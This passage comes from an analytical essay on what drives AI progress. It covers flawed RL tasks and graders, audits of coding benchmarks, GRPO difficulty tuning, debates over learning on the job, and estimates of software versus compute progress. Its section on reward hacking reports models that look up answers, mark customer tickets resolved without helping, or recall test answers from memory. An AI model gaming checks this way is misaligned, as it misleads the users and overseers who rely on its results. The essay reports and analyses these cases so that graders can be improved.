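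Mechanize says that finding and fixing such problems takes more time than any other part of the job. In one case, the model was told to push its work to the main branch, the project's main version. The model made its own copy of the project and pushed to the main branch of that copy. The grader checked only the original and gave the work a zero. To catch cases like this, the company expects each task to come with an explanation of why leading models fail it, supported by records of many attempts.

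### Reward hacking and broken tests

A grader can also be too easy to satisfy. In bug-fixing tasks, models have looked up the solution online or found it in later versions of the code that the engineer had left in the repository. Auriel W, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, describes a customer-support environment that rewards a model for marking a ticket as resolved. The quickest way to earn the reward is to click "resolve" without helping the customer. One founder told Barber and Denain that closing such loopholes takes "many many iterations". Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but the problem remained. Engineers can test a grader by telling a strong model to cheat it.

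Training on bad tasks can make a model worse. If tests depend on details that the instruction leaves out, training rewards a model for guessing them. Mechanize's Erdil says that models sometimes write in their reasoning that they don't know which internal label a test will check for, and then pick a likely one. If tests are too simple, training rewards code that passes them even if it has no other merit. Erdil thinks this caused the pop-up failure. His evidence is experience with models' transcripts rather than a controlled experiment. But if he is right, some human refinement undoes the effects of earlier tasks.

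Faults in the simulated software cause similar harm. Auriel W gives the example of a sales database that returns records that are several minutes out of date. A model that acts sensibly on those records gets a low score, so training steers it away from the correct procedure. Her rule is that if more than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment, the developer should stop blaming the model and fix the environment.

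Outsiders can inspect public benchmarks, unlike most training tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that come from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code, and it passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests came with the original programmer's solution and check the fix itself, while others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI produced this set in 2024 by asking software engineers to review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, with three engineers assigned to each task.

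They still missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, covering 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, but those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark.

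In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests passed only solutions written in one particular way. For example, one bug report was about a tool that ignored type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the report, so many correct fixes failed. This is the same fault as the unstated label on the text box. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The other seven had assorted problems.

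GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the bug report didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release history. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had been trained on more of the answers, so OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

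OpenAI later had to withdraw that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents inspected the suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decisions. This process flagged 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers working in parallel flagged 249. The engineers were also more likely to report tests that let an incomplete fix pass. They considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. AI can evidently do much of this checking now, though human reviewers still found more broken tasks.

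Both benchmarks reused tests that programmers had written for other purposes, so tasks written specially for training may be better. But Mechanize's staff say that developers will pay less for each training task than for each evaluation task, because they need far more of them, so training tasks could easily have as many faults.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* concludes that better environments are unlikely to push progress above its existing trend, even if many current tasks are bad. One reason to agree is that developers have been improving their tasks all along, so the trend already includes some gains from better tasks.

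### Setting the difficulty

As with the spreadsheet tasks, even a sound task is useless for RL if the model always passes it or always fails. The reason lies in the formula behind group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a widely used RL algorithm that, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the grader gives each attempt a reward. GRPO then calculates the advantage of each attempt, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

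Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger this effect.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at the pop-up task, and the grader gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If half succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. If all 64 fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the compute used on those attempts is wasted.

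Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the pass rate is 2% and the attempts are independent, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so the chance of at least one success is about 73%. The table gives the same calculation for other pass rates.

| Pass rate | All 64 fail | Mixed results | All 64 succeed |
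|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 2% | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 0% | 47% | 53% |

One interviewee suggested replacing a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Presumably the model has by then learned most of what it can from the task, and a harder one would be a better use of the compute. Even then, the task still provides a training signal, because almost every group of attempts includes both passes and failures.

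A developer may also keep some tasks that the model never passes, since they can become learnable later in training. But a pass rate of zero may mean that the task is impossible, so another person can check by trying to solve it without seeing the answer.

*DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, measured the effect of removing problems that give no training signal. The team trained an open model with 32 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem in a batch. It then dropped any problem on which the attempts were all correct or all incorrect, and drew new problems until the batch was full. This raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. The gain was the largest from any of five changes that together raised the score from 30% to 50%. The team added the changes one after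 another, so the order may have affected how much each seemed to contribute.

A program did all this sorting without human judgement about difficulty, so people aren't always needed to match tasks to the model's level. But as training went on, the model solved a growing share of the problems on every attempt. The program could skip those problems but couldn't write harder ones to replace them.

Compute can partly make up for a badly matched task. At a 2% pass rate, 64 attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. If the pass rate is only 0.1%, the same chance takes about 1,300 attempts, or about twenty times the compute. More pretraining may also raise the pass rate before RL begins. People can raise it too, by writing worked examples for the model to imitate. The strong human-refinement claim, that well-aimed tasks are nearly enough with today's computers, is therefore weakest for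 problems that the model never solves and nobody knows how to solve.

### Training and checking for damage

Training on the pop-up task alone would not change much. According to Mechanize's Erdil, a training run typically uses each task only a couple of times, because models generalise poorly if they see too little variety. The developer would need many tasks in which users do things that programmers don't usually test, such as pasting an entire document into a password box. The number needed depends on how much training on some failures also fixes others that weren't in the training.

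After training, the developer tests the model again on new tasks of the same kind and on everything else it is supposed to do. Erdil says a developer may have hundreds of internal versions for each one it releases. Staff keep testing these versions because a new training method can look successful while making the model worse. They run each test task dozens of times to reduce noise. If the model passes a task half the time, the pass rate measured over 64 runs will still typically be off by about 6 percentage points, which can easily hide the effect of one day's training.

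In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found damage of this kind in InstructGPT, which followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. They greatly reduced these declines by mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the RL stage, and raters liked the model's outputs just as much as before.

Some side effects are odd habits. Erdil describes models that run a ten-minute command, keep only the last ten lines of its output, find that the answer isn't there, and run the whole command again. He attributes this to training, which limits how much text a model can take in and so encourages it to save tokens, but puts no comparable pressure on it to save time. Telling the model to stop helps for only a few turns. Somebody then has to build tasks that discourage the habit, and the cycle starts again.

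As people repeatedly find and fix failures, the work shifts to abilities that are harder to grade. Mechanize's staff recall that, about a year before their discussion, a useful task could consist of a detailed instruction and tests copied from a public project. Models now follow such instructions easily. The remaining failures often involve judgement, such as when to ask a question and what to report to the user. A task writer who gets these judgements wrong may not find out until users of the released model complain, often vaguely.

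This makes skilled checking scarce. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. Managers also have to make sure that contractors don't get a language model to do the job. Another founder said that the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. These founders benefit from calling their product scarce, but a seller who turns away orders is still fairly good evidence for the weak claim that the supply of good tasks limits progress.

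Erdil goes further and says there isn't "some secret way" of improving models apart from this process. He allows one exception, making the model bigger, which he says works but is very expensive. That claim about price depends on how much improvement developers get for their spending on tasks and on computing.

### Patel's dilemma

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by Patel, argues that if models need this much special preparation, they may be further from human ability than they look. Patel reasons that building in skills one by one is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not near if they won't. By AGI, Patel means something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

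Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a standard image-recognition problem and that it would be easy to train a model to do it. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because every lab prepares its slides differently and every job is full of small tasks like this. A new employee learns them from a few explanations and some practice, but running a separate training project for each one would be impractical.

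The claim that building in skills would be pointless is the weaker half of the dilemma. A developer can teach a model to use a web browser once and give that skill to every copy, which is cheaper than having each copy learn it at work. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. Developers also sell their models today, so a skill can pay for itself even if a better way of learning makes it obsolete in two years. They don't know when that better way will arrive, and a developer that saw an even chance of it arriving soon would sensibly work on it while still buying tasks. Spending on tasks is therefore weak evidence about what developers expect.

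Learning on the job also has a practical problem. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* asks what would happen to what a model had learned when its developer replaced it a couple of months later. Built-in skills avoid this problem because the developer can train the next model on the same tasks.

The other half of the dilemma is that AGI can't be near if models don't learn on the job. One reply is that developers only need to build an AI system good enough at AI research, and copies of it could then work out how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. He adds that a developer mainly trying to automate research would not need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

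The point about slides is weak, since developers also need revenue. The other point has weakened somewhat since 2025, because models that don't learn on the job have solved open problems in mathematics. A model evidently doesn't need to learn like a child to produce original research. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because others can check a proof, while testing an idea for a new way of learning may take large experiments.

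Others argue that models can learn without changing their weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains that training a model on what it encounters at work tends either to erase older abilities or to change very little, because one job supplies so little data. It argues that, for most practical purposes, a large context window (the text a model can take in at once) and a good system of stored notes can replace this training. Amodei made a similar case in a February 2026 interview with Patel. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the code already contains so much of what a worker needs to know. Amodei replied that this was an example of a model learning a job from its context window, since it can take in code that a new engineer might need six months to learn. He later added that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens.

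That still leaves jobs in which little is written down. Patel's video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he had no comparable way to help a model get better at choosing clips. Mechanize's Erdil, speaking when GPT-5.5 was a leading model, doubted that stored notes could fill this gap. He compared them to teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner try once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to another beginner. He and a colleague also estimated that a million tokens carry only 100 to 150 kilobytes of information, far less than a person learns in six months at a company. That estimate is rough, and much of what a person learns may be irrelevant to the job. But models tend to slip back into old behaviour after being told to stop, which suggests that notes can't yet replace training.

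The most direct challenge to the dilemma is that building in skills may be how models learn to learn. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic doesn't aim to cover every skill with RL environments, and he compared the broadening of RL training to the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of text, mostly fiction, and didn't do well on other kinds. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to show abilities that nobody had specifically taught it, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. RL has likewise moved from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks, and Amodei expects this variety to produce general ability too.

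If this is right, the dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that developers build in thousands of skills because together they teach something that no single task does. Patel described a version of the same bet in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, in which practice on millions of tasks in thousands of environments would teach models to make progress on open-ended work for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity. But when Amodei made his case in the interview, Patel asked why companies were still building environments to teach models to use products such as Slack if models were already becoming good at learning from context.

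The commercial answer to Patel's question is that customers use Slack and want the model to be good at it now. A better test would be to give models an unfamiliar program and see whether those trained in more environments learn to use it faster, without further training. If they do, human refinement could eventually make further refinement less necessary. If they only get better at programs like those they practised on, developers will need people to prepare each new kind of work, and a job full of tasks like the biologist's will stay expensive to automate.

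## Dividing the credit between compute and better methods

Several research groups have tried to measure how much of AI's past progress came from more computing power and how much from better methods. Most convert the gains from better methods into an equivalent amount of compute, so that they can compare the two in the same unit.

### Effective compute

Suppose a developer used to need 10²³ FLOP to reach some level of ability, and a new training method reaches it with 2 × 10²² FLOP. The new method has an efficiency gain of 5. If the gain is the same at larger scales, using the new method with the full 10²³ FLOP makes the model as capable as one trained with the old method on 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer's effective compute is the training compute times the efficiency gain, or 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

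Software progress is the growth in the efficiency gain over time. It includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. Researchers can rarely observe it directly, so they estimate it as the improvement that compute doesn't explain. They measure how much better models have become, work out how much extra compute the old methods would have needed for the same improvement, and divide that by the extra compute developers used.

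The calculation is easiest when compute hasn't changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Software must therefore account for the whole improvement. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reports that this implies efficiency rose by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, judging by how other GPT models' scores rose with compute.

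Software progress, like the Solow residual in economics, is measured as a remainder. Economists estimate how much of a country's growth comes from extra labour and capital, and attribute the rest to technology. One of them, Moses Abramovitz, called this remainder a "measure of our ignorance". Estimates of software progress deserve the same caution because they include everything apart from training compute that made models better, plus any errors in measuring compute or ability.

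### Estimates of software progress

Ho's review describes two ways of estimating the rate. One is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line through them to see how fast the compute requirement fell. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this for many levels of ability in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and found that the requirement fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year.

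The other way is to fit an equation relating ability, compute and date to many models at once. This requires a measure of ability that works for weak and strong models alike, although most benchmarks are too hard for the former or too easy for the latter. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models got on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

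score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Because many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit puts all of them on one scale, even pairs with no benchmark in common. Epoch AI's capability index uses the same method.

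The table shows these results alongside two other estimates from Ho's review, one from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and one from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who also fitted an equation. MIRI's range is an 80% interval around Scher's overall guess. The other ranges are 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
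| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI (2025) | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The ranges are so wide mainly because developers often don't publish how much compute they used. With few models at each level of ability, a single pair can produce an absurd trend line. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would imply that efficiency improves fivefold each month, or about 240 million times (5¹²) in a year.

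Fitting an equation avoids such outliers but requires assumptions. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, an assumption that Ho, its first author, now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Benchmark scores can also overstate progress if developers train for the benchmarks.

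The most important weakness of these estimates for the dispute over human refinement is that they all cover post-training poorly, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. Some include post-training gains, but they mostly reflect pretraining. Ho found only a few separate figures for post-training. One study estimated that the early reasoning models' advantage on certain science and mathematics benchmarks was equivalent to using roughly ten times the compute. Anthropic once gave an informal, unexplained figure of threefold a year for post-training.

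Ho's best guess is that software progress across all of training, including post-training, multiplies effective compute by about 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho suggests that these numbers are somewhat arbitrary. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as it did for most of the past decade, and software adds another factor of 10, effective compute grows fortyfold. Software then accounts for 62% of the growth measured in logarithms, which turn multiplied gains into sums. Its share is 33% at the low end of Ho's interval and 74% at the high end, so the division of credit remains very uncertain.

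### Gains that grow with scale

Ho also doubts that developers have invented enough to explain a rate of 10 times a year. That rate would compound to about a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data might be part of the explanation, and some methods may also become more valuable as developers use more compute.

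Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer, the architecture that nearly all large language models have used since 2017, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network) that it replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens.

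They began with ablations, which means replacing one part of a model with an older version to see how much the newer one helps. Their Transformer had 3.6 million weights, tiny by current standards. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most changes made little difference:

| Newer method | Older method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.87× |
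| Rescaling values before each block of the network | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older ones | Under 1.05× |

The combined effect was smaller than these figures suggest. The team built a "retro" Transformer by reversing four of the newer choices together. The separate gains multiply to 3.43, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. The researchers suggest that changing one choice at a time exaggerates what each contributed. By analogy, a Model T engine would probably work even worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it.

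Altogether, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at this small scale. Adding other papers' estimates for better datasets, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) brought the total gain to about 60-fold. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, more than 350 times the total from these known inventions.

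The team then trained both architectures at several sizes, up to 29 million weights for the Transformers and 11 million for the LSTMs, and compared how their losses fell with compute. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3 times at a loss of 5.3 to 26 times at a loss of 4.4. Ho places these two points at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But the modern Transformer's small advantage over the retro one barely changed with scale, and the same was true of the AdamW optimizer's advantage.

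A scale-dependent improvement is one whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of compute used, as the Transformer's did. If the gain follows a power law, the two points determine its exponent:

exponent = log(26 / 6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.42

gain at compute C ≈ 6.3 × (C / 10¹⁵)^0.42

Ten times the compute therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.6 times as large. At 10²³ FLOP, which is 10⁸ times the starting compute, the formula gives a gain of roughly 14,000.

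Gundlach and colleagues fitted whole curves rather than two points and got a total of 21,400 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That total includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, taken from other papers, so the two calculations agree only on the order of magnitude. From 2012 to 2023, the period Epoch AI studied, models used less compute and the team's total was 6,930. The gap is therefore a factor of about 3 instead of 350.

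Two changes account for 91% of the 21,400-fold gain, again measured in logarithms. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer contributes a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data contributes a factor of nearly 10. The team calculated the second factor from a formula with the original Chinchilla constants instead of measuring it. The corrected constants give a factor of about 5. Using them would mostly move credit from the Chinchilla rule to the Transformer, because the overall advantage over the LSTM comes from the measured curves.

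Scale dependence can make software seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with increasing compute. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM would rise by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of 2, which would count as zero progress. A rate of software progress therefore means little unless the researcher says which older method is the baseline.

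Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates how much of the gain needed more compute. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions would have reduced the compute needed to match an older model by a factor of 155 instead of 21,400. That requirement would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the smaller gain would still have come from the switch to the Transformer.

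These results support the compute side by showing that a developer could keep the same architecture and still record rapid software progress as it bought more chips. But people had to invent the Transformer first, and those chips would have been far less useful without it.

### Why the shares depend on the order

When a method's value depends on compute, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a developer starts with an LSTM trained on 10¹⁵ FLOP and ends with a Transformer trained on 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that a Transformer matches an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute at the lower scale and 26 times as much at the higher one. The final model then matches an LSTM trained with 26 × 30, or 780, times the original compute.

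The developer could have made the two changes in either order. If it adds compute first, the extra compute brings a factor of 30, and the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer then brings a factor of 26. If it switches first, the switch brings a factor of only 6.3, and the extra compute then appears to bring a factor of 124, because it also increases the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

| Order | Gain from compute | Gain from the method | Method's share (in logarithms) |
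|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 30× | 26× | 49% |
| Method first | 124× | 6.3× | 28% |

The final model is the same in either order. The 21 points between 28% and 49% are a gain that requires both changes, and each order credits all of it to the change that comes second. If the method's advantage had stayed at 6.3, its share would have been 35% in either order. The two orders differ more at larger scales. Extending the same curve to 10²³ FLOP gives the method 34% of the credit if compute comes first and 7% if the method comes first.

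Shapley values are the usual compromise. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide the winnings of a group whose members achieve more together than separately. Each member's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. With two changes there are two orders, so the method in the example above gets the average of 49% and 28%, or about 38%.

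In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu applied this to programs that classify photographs. They fitted an equation that predicted accuracy from a model's compute, the number of training images and the year, which stood in for the quality of algorithms. The credit each input gets depends on the order in which the inputs are changed, so they averaged it over all six possible orders. Between AlexNet, a famous 2012 network, and the later ResNeXt-101, algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement and compute for 29%. Between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, which had far more training images, algorithms accounted for 25%, compute for 50% and data for 25%. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that compute and algorithms had mattered about equally overall, with algorithms mattering more early on and compute more later.

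They also showed how much an estimate of software progress depends on the chosen level of performance. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved about every eight months, while the compute needed for 88% halved in less than one month. Early models could reach 60% with more compute but might never have reached 88%, so almost all of the credit for reaching 88% goes to algorithms.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of language models used Shapley values to divide the credit, attributing 5–40% to algorithms and the rest to compute and the amount of training data. The forum post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists two other Epoch estimates of algorithms' share. Epoch's website gave 35%, probably because it used a slower rate of compute growth for comparison. Ho's informal estimate was about 50%, apparently because it included post-training.

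*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) splits the credit for methods between those that spread through the whole industry and those specific to one company. The training compute of the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated contribution of either kind of method. According to the study, methods made a modest contribution to the most capable models, but both kinds mattered much more for small, efficient ones.

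Shapley values are a reasonable way to share credit, but they don't show what would have happened with less compute or fewer inventions. In the LSTM example, a developer without the new method would have gained a factor of 30, and one without the extra compute a factor of 6.3. A government deciding whether to restrict chips, or a developer deciding whom to hire, needs numbers like these rather than the 38%.

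### How far to trust the scale-dependent gains

The 21,400-fold figure depends on extrapolating the curves by more than five orders of magnitude, so a small change in slope makes a large difference. Gundlach and colleagues' training runs ranged from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. Forethought, describing the same experiments, puts the Transformer's gain at about 28-fold at 10¹⁷ FLOP. Using that as the second point would lower the exponent from 0.42 to 0.32 and the gain at 10²³ FLOP from 14,000-fold to about 2,500-fold. The gain would still grow with scale, but much more slowly.

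Nobody has trained an LSTM with close to 10²³ FLOP, so the baseline at that scale is also hypothetical. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and little time on LSTMs. Gundlach's team tuned both with equal effort but acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They have seen this happen with optimizers. Many researchers thought plain gradient descent was much worse for training Transformers than Adam, the usual alternative, until a study found that small batches and high momentum removed most of the difference.

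The study may also understate scale dependence, since it covers only one set of innovations. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of 2, because such models are hard to test at small scale. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain grew with compute. Although the two estimates differ, both suggest that a constant factor of 2 is too low.

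Other experiments with small models have found larger gains than would be expected from Gundlach's list of inventions. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the study's authors, looks at the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contestants have to use the same data and eight H100 chips, so a faster time has to come from better methods. The records imply an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year, measured against 2019 methods. From 2019 to 2023, this would compound to 6.8 times, compared with the 2.9 times expected from the study's experiments.

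The author suspects that the study missed some inventions, but also that contestants have found tricks that work only for this contest. Another weakness of the comparison is that the figure of 6.8 seems to be based on an assumption of steady progress, not on measurements from the years in question. The contest began in 2024, and 6.8 is about what four years at the average rate would give. The contest is better evidence that many small improvements don't depend much on scale, since models nearly three times as large showed similar or slightly smaller gains.

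Recent progress is also evidence against scale as the main explanation. If software progress came mostly from scaling up a few old inventions, it should slow when training runs stop growing. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Anthropic's relatively small training runs in 2026 fit this pattern. Ho thinks better data probably explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

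The gains from post-training may also depend on scale. Forethought thinks this is likely for reinforcement learning, because small models may succeed too rarely to learn much. But it knows of no experiment that measures how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

### Where human refinement goes in these estimates

None of these estimates measures human refinement separately. Suppose engineers notice that their model is bad at editing spreadsheets, write several thousand tasks and graders, and train the model on them until it does well. How much this work adds to an estimate of software progress depends on how the researcher measures ability.

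A study based on loss would miss nearly all of the task writers' contribution. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of web text, and the NanoGPT contest does much the same. Training a model on spreadsheet tasks would hardly change that loss, just as OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o despite being far more capable. The finding that two inventions account for 91% of the gain therefore applies to predicting text and doesn't show how much task writers contributed.

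A study based on benchmarks would record the improvement if a benchmark included similar tasks, but it would count the engineers' work together with gains from a new optimizer, a cleaner dataset, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. Training on the tasks also uses compute. Researchers who count this compute will credit some of the improvement to it, while those who can't find out how much the developer used will credit all of it to software. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* separated the effects of public datasets from those of model designs and found larger gains from the datasets, but it did not test tasks or graders.

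So the rate of software progress doesn't show how much human refinement matters. Ho's best guess of 10 times a year is consistent with task writers contributing most of the gain or almost none of it. To measure their contribution, researchers would need to know how much compute went into each stage of training, which tasks the developer added, and how the model would have done without them. Even then, the division of credit would again depend on whether tasks or compute were counted first, because tasks and the compute to train on them are each worth little without the other.

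Developers have most of this information but publish little of it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study whether AI systems that help with AI research could make progress accelerate, and they list what they would most like companies to disclose. They write that one of the largest unknowns is how companies divide research spending between people, data, compute for experiments and compute for running models that help with research.

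## How much of the gain comes from better data

Most estimates of software progress combine the gains from better data and better algorithms. Separating them would help show how much people contribute, because some kinds of training data take a lot of human work.

### Millidge's argument

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho considers Millidge's argument the best one for this view.

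Millidge's main example compares two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Their architectures and training setups are almost identical, but Qwen3 is far better. Millidge thought a model trained on an endless supply of Llama 2's data would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3. In this view, nearly all of the difference comes from Qwen3's data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the abilities people test.

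The comparison isn't quite even, because Qwen3 also used more compute. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained every model in the family on 36 trillion tokens. Meta used 2 trillion for Llama 2. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights took about twice as much compute as the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion. Qwen3 also had reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Llama 2 did not.

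Still, the extra tokens also changed the makeup of the training data. Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of them as textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. The developers then used software to label over 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety so they could adjust the mixture.

Millidge compares such a model to a child whose parents have coached them for one exam since birth. That child will easily outscore an equally gifted child who has never seen similar questions. Llama 2 can probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 than such a model can, but nobody tests models on those posts.

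This raises the possibility that better data mostly makes models better at tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that newer models scored higher on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, than older models trained with the same compute. But when the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on relevant tasks before testing it, that advantage disappeared. They don't regard such practice as cheating, since a developer can train on a type of question without having seen the test. Their result supports Millidge's view that data aimed at the test explains much of the measured progress. It also suggests that some of this progress is shallow, because a little practice let the older models catch up.

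Millidge also saw a return to expert systems, for which developers asked specialists for rules. Developers now pay specialists for worked examples that a model learns to imitate. The comparison fits these examples, which show the model how to do the job, better than it fits RL tasks. Like Patel, Millidge took the need for so much preparation as a reason to expect AGI somewhat later.

Millidge proposed testing the claim about data by training models with an old and a new recipe, each on an old and a new dataset, using the same compute every time. Millidge expected the datasets to make more difference than the recipes.

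### Seven years of recipes and datasets

The comparison of public datasets and model designs mentioned above, which Dwarkesh Patel's website published in 2026, was a test much like this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team picked one published model recipe and one public dataset. For 2019, they paired GPT-2's recipe with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For 2025, they paired the recipe of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, with Ultra-FineWeb, about a trillion English tokens selected from the web.

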